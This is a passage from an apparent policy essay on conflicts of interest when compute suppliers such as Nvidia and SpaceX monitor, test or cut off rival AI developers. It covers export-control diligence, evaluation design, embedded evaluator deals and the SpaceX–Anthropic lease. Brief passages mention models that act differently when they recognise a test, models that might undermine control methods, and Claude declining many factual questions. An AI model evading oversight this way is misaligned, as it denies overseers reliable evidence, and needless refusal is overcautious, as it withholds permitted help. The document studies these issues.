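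If they are, a seller that looked only at the name on the order might have missed Megaspeed. That helps Nvidia's defence on those orders, but it does not show what Nvidia knew about its own sales to Megaspeed.

Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed before anyone required it to. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. He acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions about Megaspeed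 and promised to cooperate with the government.

Huang has changed his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When two House committees interviewed him on 1 December 2026, he no longer denied that smuggling had occurred, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

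The interview produced little evidence of how Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed. By the Republican majority's account, Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made, how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for customer diligence. The account leaves open whether Nvidia investigated Megaspeed thoroughly and found nothing, or never looked closely. It also comes from politicians who were critical of Huang, and a chief executive need not know every customer file.

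Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the Senate hearing of boosting Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence doesn't establish that. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the May 2025 request for its records. An honest company that had just learned of a problem might do this, but so might one that overlooked risks until it feared discovery, so it matters when Nvidia was first warned. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* reports that, by Teter's own account, US authorities had already sought Megaspeed-related records in late 2024. If so, Nvidia had some notice about half a year before it stopped sales, though a records request is not a finding that a customer broke the law.

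The government's conduct is also in dispute. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises a *New York Times* account based on unnamed officials. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior department official. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that the investigation then stalled. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". If a supplier could slow an investigation in this way, it would be less likely to be caught, and even a very large fine would deter it less.

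Nvidia has since become stricter. Besides limiting the share of revenue that cloud companies may earn in China, it has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has formed a committee to oversee export controls. The formula predicts this kind of change, because a scandal raises both the chance of discovery and the damage to a company's reputation. But the new compliance staff still work for the company that makes the sale, whereas the Gujarat experiment stopped factories from controlling their auditors' pay.

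### How far a cloud company is in the same position

Chip sellers and cloud companies both lose income when they turn a customer away, and both may own shares in their customers. But a chip seller collects most of its money when it delivers the hardware, while a cloud company collects fees for as long as the service lasts. If the supplier discovers a violation in the second year of a contract, a chip seller has already been paid and risks only future orders. A cloud company could still lose the remaining fees, so it may have a stronger motive to keep quiet at that stage.

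A cloud company also has less excuse for not knowing, because it still controls the machines, whereas a chip seller may not know where its products are once a reseller has them. Nvidia is trying to track its chips better with software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect smuggling. Better information could make Nvidia's checks more effective, but it would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it did not know, so a seller worried about liability might prefer to know less.

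Nvidia's own models are a minor part of its business, and it has little to gain commercially from stopping a company like Megaspeed, which rents out chips. In such cases it is therefore biased mainly towards leniency, at least until a scandal makes it overcautious. Google or SpaceX might gain customers by stopping a rival developer, so either could be too strict as well as too lenient.

The penalties differ too. A company that knowingly breaks export controls can face criminal charges, but no federal rule requires an American cloud company to report a domestic customer's dangerous training run, so the fine in the formula is zero in that case. The supplier would risk only its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, and it would risk very little if outsiders could not learn what it had seen.

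## What a rival learns by monitoring or testing a developer's models

A supplier learns a good deal by monitoring a customer, even if it never reports that customer. If the supplier also sells models, its product team would find much of this information useful, but sharing it with them would breach the supplier's neutrality.

### What compute records give away

Cloud companies have some of this information even if nobody asks them to check for safety. A developer that wants tens of thousands of chips has to ask well in advance, because the supplier must find the space, power and hardware. The supplier can therefore learn about a rival's next training run from a large reservation months before the run starts, and can later confirm the details from the bill.

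The supplier can also learn about a rival's progress from telemetry, the measurements a data centre automatically takes of its machines. If the rival's machines switch from training to answering large numbers of outside requests, the supplier may guess that a launch is near. A long pause during a training run might mean something has gone wrong.

The supplier can also use the total computation to guess the size of the model:

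**Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model trains on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that a given amount of computation produced the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the run of 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example would produce a model with about 930 billion parameters, trained on about 18.5 trillion tokens. But a developer may use more data per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same computation gives about 410 billion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. So even with a good estimate of its rival's computation, the supplier would have a much vaguer idea of the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

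A compute provider has a harder time observing a customer's methods without the customer's code or data, though it may get hints by applying workload classifiers, like the one Heim and colleagues cite, to telemetry.

Cloud suppliers learn about a rival's products mainly through their own marketplaces, which bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. A supplier can see which businesses buy Claude there and how quickly their use is growing, which would help it sell them a competing model such as Gemini or Nova.

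| What the supplier has | Schedule | Scale | Methods | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and reservations | Start and length of large projects | Chips and chip-hours | Choice of hardware | Marketplace sales |
| Telemetry | Pauses, restarts and the end of a run | How hard the chips are working | Hints about the type of model | Growth in use |
| Workload classification | When training gives way to serving users | Share of capacity used for training | Broad type of work | Signs of a coming launch |
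| Access to the model | How close an unreleased version is to completion | Little | Behaviour and weaknesses | Strengths compared with the supplier's own models |

Most of these records would exist without a safety scheme, but the scheme would add the customer's explanations of them. In one case Heim and colleagues describe, a customer shows its supplier that it used its computing power to train several smaller models instead of one large one. This evidence would help an inspector apply a threshold, but a competitor would also learn from it how the customer divides up its research.

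Some of what a supplier learns is already public, such as the size of Anthropic's largest compute commitments, and no single supplier sees all of Anthropic's work. The most valuable secrets are therefore probably when Anthropic trains its models and what it uses its computing capacity for.

Some suppliers have also obtained secrets by contract. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and its confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. FTC staff found that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might be unable to get. The staff described this as an area to watch and did not accuse anyone of misusing the information.

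### Why a developer may hold back

Chrysovalantou Milliou's *Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow* (2004) models a company that must reveal some of its research to a supplier that also competes with it. The supplier's product division can use the results, so the company does less research. In the model, the disclosure raises the supplier's profit and lowers the company's.

A fall in the expected return on research can cause a larger percentage fall in research spending. Suppose a developer that spends $x million on research earns 20√x million dollars from it if the results stay secret. Its most profitable budget is $100 million, which earns $200 million. Now suppose the developer believes there is a 50% chance that its supplier will pass the results to a competing team, which would halve its earnings. It then expects to earn 25% less from any budget, or 15√x million dollars, and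 its most profitable budget falls by 44%, to about $56 million.

This calculation depends only on what the developer believes. Even if the supplier has honest staff and a firewall that works perfectly, the developer cannot verify this, so it still cuts its own budget. In *Vertical Integration, Innovation and Foreclosure* (2011), Allain, Chambolle and Rey found that the threat of imitation can cause the same kind of hold-up as the threat of poor service.

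Leaks sometimes benefit the public. Milliou found that a firewall could reduce overall welfare, because it stops the integrated company from using what it learns to improve its own product or make it more cheaply. If Google learned from a customer how to make a model harder to misuse, Gemini's users would be safer. But a faster training method would spread just as easily, and leaks would give the developer less reason to work on either.

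Fear of leaks can also weaken the safety check. A developer that expects its answers to reach a competitor will tell the inspector as little as the rules allow. It might also split its work among more suppliers than it needs, so none of them can recognise a large run.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

The closest precedent is Amazon's shopping website, where the company sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In *Amazon Scooped Up Data From Its Own Sellers to Launch Competing Products*, published in April 2020, Dana Mattioli of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used sellers' data when developing own-brand goods. More than 20 former employees spoke to the newspaper. Amazon said its policy forbade employees from using data on individual sellers in this way, and it opened an internal investigation.

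Amazon employees could look at combined figures for several sellers, but these did not always conceal an individual seller's sales. In one report they consulted, on a car-boot organiser, a small company called Fortem accounted for 99.95% of the sales. Amazon later sold similar organisers under its own brand. Anonymous totals for frontier training could have the same weakness. If a cloud company's "large AI customers" were Anthropic and two start-ups, anyone who saw their total compute use would know roughly how much Anthropic was using.

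The European Commission had opened its own investigation in 2019. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that large amounts of private seller data were flowing into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business. The data included orders, revenue, visits to sellers' offers and customers' guarantee claims. The Commission thought that Amazon was using the data to choose which products to sell and to set prices, which let it avoid some of the normal risks of retail.

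Amazon disagreed, and the Commission never made a final ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. In December 2022 Amazon settled the case by promising not to use private data about independent sellers in its competing retail business. The promise applies to both individual and combined figures, whether employees or automated tools use them. It lasts five years, an independent trustee monitors it, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue for breaking it.

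According to the Commission, Amazon's software routinely passed along seller data, so no employee had to spy on a particular seller. A cloud company could have the same problem if its model team planned its own training with a system that recorded the use of all the company's chips.

Complaints about Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), are weaker evidence of leaks. Daisuke Wakabayashi of the *New York Times* reported in *Prime Leverage* (2019) that software companies accused AWS of copying products that had become popular on its cloud. In the best-known case, AWS began offering Elasticsearch, a search program developed by the company Elastic, as its own service in 2015. Andi Gutmans, an AWS vice president, called the article "silly and off-base" and said that customers had asked for such services and that open-source licences allowed any company to build them.

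Elasticsearch's code was public, so AWS did not need confidential information to copy it. Usage records might have helped AWS choose which programs to copy, but people outside Amazon also knew that Elasticsearch was popular. The case still shows that a cloud company will compete with its customers' products when it can. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the code and parameters of their main models secret, which protects them from this kind of copying unless a safety test gives the cloud company access.

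### How a tester can change the result

A capability evaluation can reveal more to a competitor than monitoring does, and its result depends heavily on the tester's skill. When a model fails at a dangerous task, it may be incapable of the task, but it may also have refused or needed better instructions. Good testers therefore try different prompts, give the model useful software and let it make many attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

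**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Suppose better prompts raise a model's chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 5%. A tester who makes one attempt with a poor prompt will almost certainly see the model fail, while one who makes 100 attempts with good prompts will almost certainly see it succeed at least once. Both could report their results truthfully, so a supplier could test hard to delay a rival or lightly to protect an investment. A regulator could fix the number of attempts, but requiring testers to write good prompts would be much harder.

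An honest competitor may also understate the danger, because it knows its own models better than anyone else's. After testing OpenAI's models in 2025, Anthropic said that designing test scenarios involved "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (quoted by VentureBeat). It thought testers did better when organisations compared notes, since no research team could try every useful idea alone.

Testers also need to see more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Danger can also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it carries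 out this kind of evaluation, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on who makes it, since a test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm during development.

To assess a model properly, a compute supplier might need to study unreleased versions, training records and internal safety measures. This is a problem when the supplier competes with the developer, because the same material would also help it most in building a competing model.

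### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and later published the results. The tests focused more on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, than on ability. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to customers. Both companies ran the tests through developer APIs, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

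*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's report, found no severe misalignment in any of the models but some worrying behaviour in simulated situations. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly because they were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following the right instructions when a developer's conflicted with a user's, but easier than o3 or o4-mini to persuade to break its safety rules. On a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

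Anthropic published a result in which a competitor's model beat one of its best models, and OpenAI reported strengths in Claude. Competitors can evidently produce useful tests of each other and admit unflattering findings. But neither company could delay the other's products. Neither faced a fine over the results, and a poor score on a model already on sale was unlikely to do its developer much damage. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was not part of the exercise. Each company could also have withdrawn at any time, so neither had much reason to agree to a test it expected to be embarrassing.

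A dispute in the summer of 2025 showed how hard it is to separate safety testing from competition. In *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025), Kylie Robison of *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, replied that testing competitors' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

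A safety test can also reveal a model's commercial value. A company that asks a competitor's model to find flaws in software learns how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands and how useful it would be to a paying programmer. A rule on what testers may do with the answers would be difficult to enforce, because researchers cannot forget what they have seen when they return to work on their own models.

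### METR at Anthropic

Developers have begun to give more access to testers that don't sell competing models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would receive "employee-like access". According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

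Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it. That condition would rule out Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all hold equity in Anthropic, whatever precautions they took. Anthropic also said that compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish. Its integrated suppliers already know much about the compute it uses in their own data centres.

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

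METR published its first large assessment under close access in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

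Outsiders cannot fully check what a rival learns by monitoring or testing a developer's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from this work, which began before the October announcement. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

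When Britain's parliamentary committee on business and trade asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full version. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. If Google or SpaceX had done the assessment, a competing developer would have received the evidence that Anthropic withheld from Parliament.

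### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

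Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

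OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before release. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can tell the public which of its requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

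Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are using selected models, training data and monitoring records to investigate whether models might try to undermine the methods used to control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

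METR's task is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor has a reason to please a client that might buy it, even if the assessor has never sold a competing model.

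METR now works with both companies, so it could in principle carry secrets between them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that both developers worried about this and had discussed having their own staff watch the review teams and barring reviewers from working at two developers at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

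Outsiders may also try to steal what an evaluator knows. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

### Government institutes and hired auditors

Government testers have no product to sell and do not depend on a developer's fees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private testers including METR and Apollo. It said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. But the institutes relied on voluntary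 agreements for access, so a developer could refuse them a model it was worried about.

Commercial auditors are about to take on a larger role. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. They also promised to set up internal safety teams by then and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary. None of the dated ones covers what an auditor may publish, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

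| Tester | Access | Publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Publishes its own assessments; Anthropic can require some redactions | METR took no payment for its November assessment; Anthropic supplied free model use |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Controls its report, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
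| American and British institutes | Early and near-final versions of some models | Have published joint reports | Governments |
| Auditors under the December commitments | For each company and its auditor to settle | No dated commitment | The company that hires them |

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict that led Gujarat's auditors to misreport pollution. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which it named as an embedded evaluator in September. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that such work should not operate this way. It also told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models work.

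Google, Nvidia and SpaceX will have auditors for their own models under the December agreement. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest suppliers of cloud capacity, are not among the six signatories. The agreement's promises with deadlines also concern each company's own models, so they don't require any auditor to check how a supplier treats its rivals or uses their data.

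## The SpaceX and Anthropic lease and its claimed safety condition

One supplier has already claimed the power to cut off a rival on safety grounds. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built to train its Grok models. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then wrote on the social network X that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

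### Whether the contract contains it

SpaceX has not filed its agreements with Anthropic, so the public can't check them for the condition. SpaceX summarised them in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus dated 3 June, shortly before its stock-market listing. The summary covers the price, the chips, Anthropic's rights to its own models and data, and each side's right to leave. SpaceX added that it could take the capacity back for its own projects if it needed to. It mentioned no safety condition. Anthropic described the same right to leave in its registration statement in October.

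A summary can omit terms, and Musk may have been referring to a clause, common in cloud contracts, that lets a supplier suspend a customer for breaking its usage rules. Or he may have been describing SpaceX's ordinary right to end the agreements in grander terms.

Musk's wording leaves open who would judge harm, and on what evidence. If SpaceX decided, Musk would in effect be the judge, because according to the prospectus he would hold about 82.4% of the shareholder votes after the listing and could choose most of the board. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, worried less about the provision than about who would apply it, since Musk "can change his mind".

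Anthropic's known statements about the deal do not confirm that it agreed to Musk's condition. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price. Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, said the capacity would mainly serve Claude subscribers.

### The terms the companies filed

The agreements have changed at least once since May. Willison (2026) quotes the original prospectus, which included no minimum period before either side could give notice. SpaceX added one in June. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares company filings, quotes an October statement from Anthropic that covers two agreements with a higher price and later notice dates.

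| Filing | Monthly payment | Earliest notice by either side | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May | $1.25 billion, less in May and June | Any time | 90 days |
| SpaceX, 3 June | The same, for about 325,000 GPUs | After three months | 90 days |
| Anthropic, 26 October | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | 90 days |

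Under the October terms, either company could exit the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

Press reports gave very different totals because they assumed different durations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) applied the May price to three years. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, which would bind both sides for about nine months. The terms in the June prospectus bound them for only about six months, or $7.5 billion at the full price. The $120.5 billion in Anthropic's filing is also a maximum, payable only if neither side leaves before the agreements end in 2029.

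Musk gave a second reason for taking the capacity back. In posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term and might need the computing power itself if supply became "super tight". He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". On 1 June he added that the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Within a month of the first announcement, he had moved from a safety reason to a commercial one that matches what SpaceX told investors.

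### SpaceX's letter to the regulator

On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement. American companies do not have to file most ordinary contracts, but they must file any contract on which their business is "substantially dependent".

SpaceX replied on 1 June that it was not dependent on Anthropic. It wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing power was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that it had negotiated the flexibility for either party to leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". The SEC published the correspondence on 13 July (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

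Anthropic has since reportedly become SpaceX's largest source of income. In its filings, SpaceX attributed 19.5% of its second-quarter revenue and 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.575 billion to an unnamed "Customer B". The third-quarter share is worth about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the customer is Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment. The monthly figure is consistent with the report, since it lies between the June price and the full October price.

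SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and made its first profit in the third quarter. Its claim that it could easily replace Anthropic therefore matters more now than it did in June.

### Ending the lease without finding any harm

If the agreements contained a harm clause and SpaceX used it, Anthropic could dispute which model had done what and whether that amounted to harm. To use the notice clause, SpaceX only has to send a letter and doesn't have to give a reason. A court or regulator would therefore have no finding to review, and Musk could still tell the public that safety was the reason.

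SpaceX might not have to send the letter to influence Anthropic. Suppose it asked Anthropic to postpone a model it considered dangerous, shortly before a Grok launch. Anthropic would know that if it refused, it could lose a large part of its capacity three months later. Nobody outside the conversation could tell whether SpaceX was worried about the model, the competition, or both. Anthropic has some protection because it can also threaten to leave, as long as SpaceX needs the rent.

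However, the notice clause would be a poor way to stop an emergency, because a customer keeps its machines for the full 90 days. If the 325,000 GPUs in the June agreement were all as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 10²⁷ operations in that time, roughly ten times as many as the training run in the earlier worked example. Most of the capacity serves Claude's users rather than training, but a harmful model could also do damage while serving users.

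Neither side can give notice before January. Until then, a harm clause would give SpaceX another way to take the machines back, which it could otherwise do only after a breach of contract or with Anthropic's consent. The October amendments made the first notice date later, so unless the agreements contain an unpublished clause, Musk has less power to reclaim the compute quickly than he had under the June terms.

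### Would cutting Anthropic off be profitable?

The profitability test described earlier compares the rental profit a supplier loses by cutting off a rival with the extra profit it earns from its own models. For SpaceX, only the rent figure comes from a filing.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3.1 billion a month | Anthropic's filing, at full delivery |
| SpaceX's profit margin on the rent | 70% | Assumed; an analyst's estimates for the original deal imply more than 62% |
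| Revenue Anthropic would lose | $2 billion a month | Assumed; about half its monthly average in the second quarter |
| Share of that revenue moving to SpaceX's models | 5% | Assumed |
| SpaceX's profit margin on its models | 60% | Assumed |

Each month, SpaceX would give up $2.17 billion in rental profit, and its models would earn an extra $60 million. It would gain overall only if new tenants replaced more than 97% of the lost profit. One month with the machines unrented would cancel three years of the extra model earnings. The calculation leaves out any loss on shares because SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic.

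| Share moving to SpaceX's models | Monthly gain on its models | Net result if it recovers 90% of the rental profit | Net result if it recovers 50% | Break-even recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 million | −$157 million | −$1,025 million | 97% |
| 20% | $240 million | +$23 million | −$845 million | 89% |
| 40% | $480 million | +$263 million | −$605 million | 78% |

The first row is probably the most realistic. Antoine Chkaiban, the analyst behind the margin estimate, told Roytburg in May that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which could bring it some of Claude Code's users, but OpenAI and Google would probably pick up more of Anthropic's customers.

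Prices roughly indicate how much rent SpaceX could recover. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.27 per GPU-hour. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports, citing a note by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic might not renew its lease of about 50,000 H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering them to others from early 2027 at around $5 an hour.

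If SpaceX could rent out everything Anthropic uses at the same discount, with no gap between tenants and no change in running costs, it would recover about 93% of its rental profit. If 5% of the lost revenue also moved to SpaceX's models, SpaceX would end up roughly $100 million a month worse off. This estimate compares an asking price for one type of chip with an average across several, and the October price per chip is not public.

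The three-month notice period would let SpaceX look for a new tenant while Anthropic is still paying, so the data centre would be less likely to end up empty than after a sudden cut-off.

### Dependent on the rent, or free to replace it

Musk's recent remarks suggest that SpaceX values the income from renting out its computing power more than using that power itself. The *New York Times* reported on 23 November that Musk had told employees SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI (summarised in 凤凰网, *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手*, 2026). He thought it could make more money renting computing power to competitors than using all of it for its own products. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told staff to care about how much each chip earned, not its benchmark scores. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because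 we can't compete", and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could be fired.

Even if SpaceX took back Colossus 1, using it for Grok would be awkward. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting it to two other sites more than ten miles away, and that its mix of chip generations and ageing network caused further problems. SpaceX would probably need another tenant.

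Musk is still trying to compete, though. He told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. If Grok improved, it would attract a larger share of any customers leaving Claude, and SpaceX would gain more from cutting Anthropic off.

The argument that scarcity frees SpaceX starts from its letter to the SEC. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract under which Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, and Musk said in November that Google wanted more. But SpaceX would need more than three further contracts of that size to replace Anthropic's full rent. It has also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which it would have had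 little reason to do if tenants were waiting at the old price.

SpaceX also plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, and losing a third of its revenue would be hard while it is building them. For now, its need for that revenue outweighs the freedom that scarcity gives it to end the whole lease at once. It has more freedom to drop part of the lease, because finding a tenant for 50,000 chips is much easier than finding tenants for several hundred thousand.

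This restraint could weaken during 2027. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk first replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, then said Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted far more capacity. If the executives are right, SpaceX will soon have little future rent to lose. It would lose about three months' rent on one agreement and one month's on the other if it gave notice on the earliest dates.

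Anthropic might still need the machines at that point. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that SpaceX can give notice before the replacement capacity arrives. The chip company AMD has agreed to supply up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. Another 401 megawatts from the data-centre company TeraWulf should start arriving late that year. If either is late, Anthropic would depend on a competitor that no longer expects to keep it as a customer.

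## Industries in which the gatekeeper competed with those it policed

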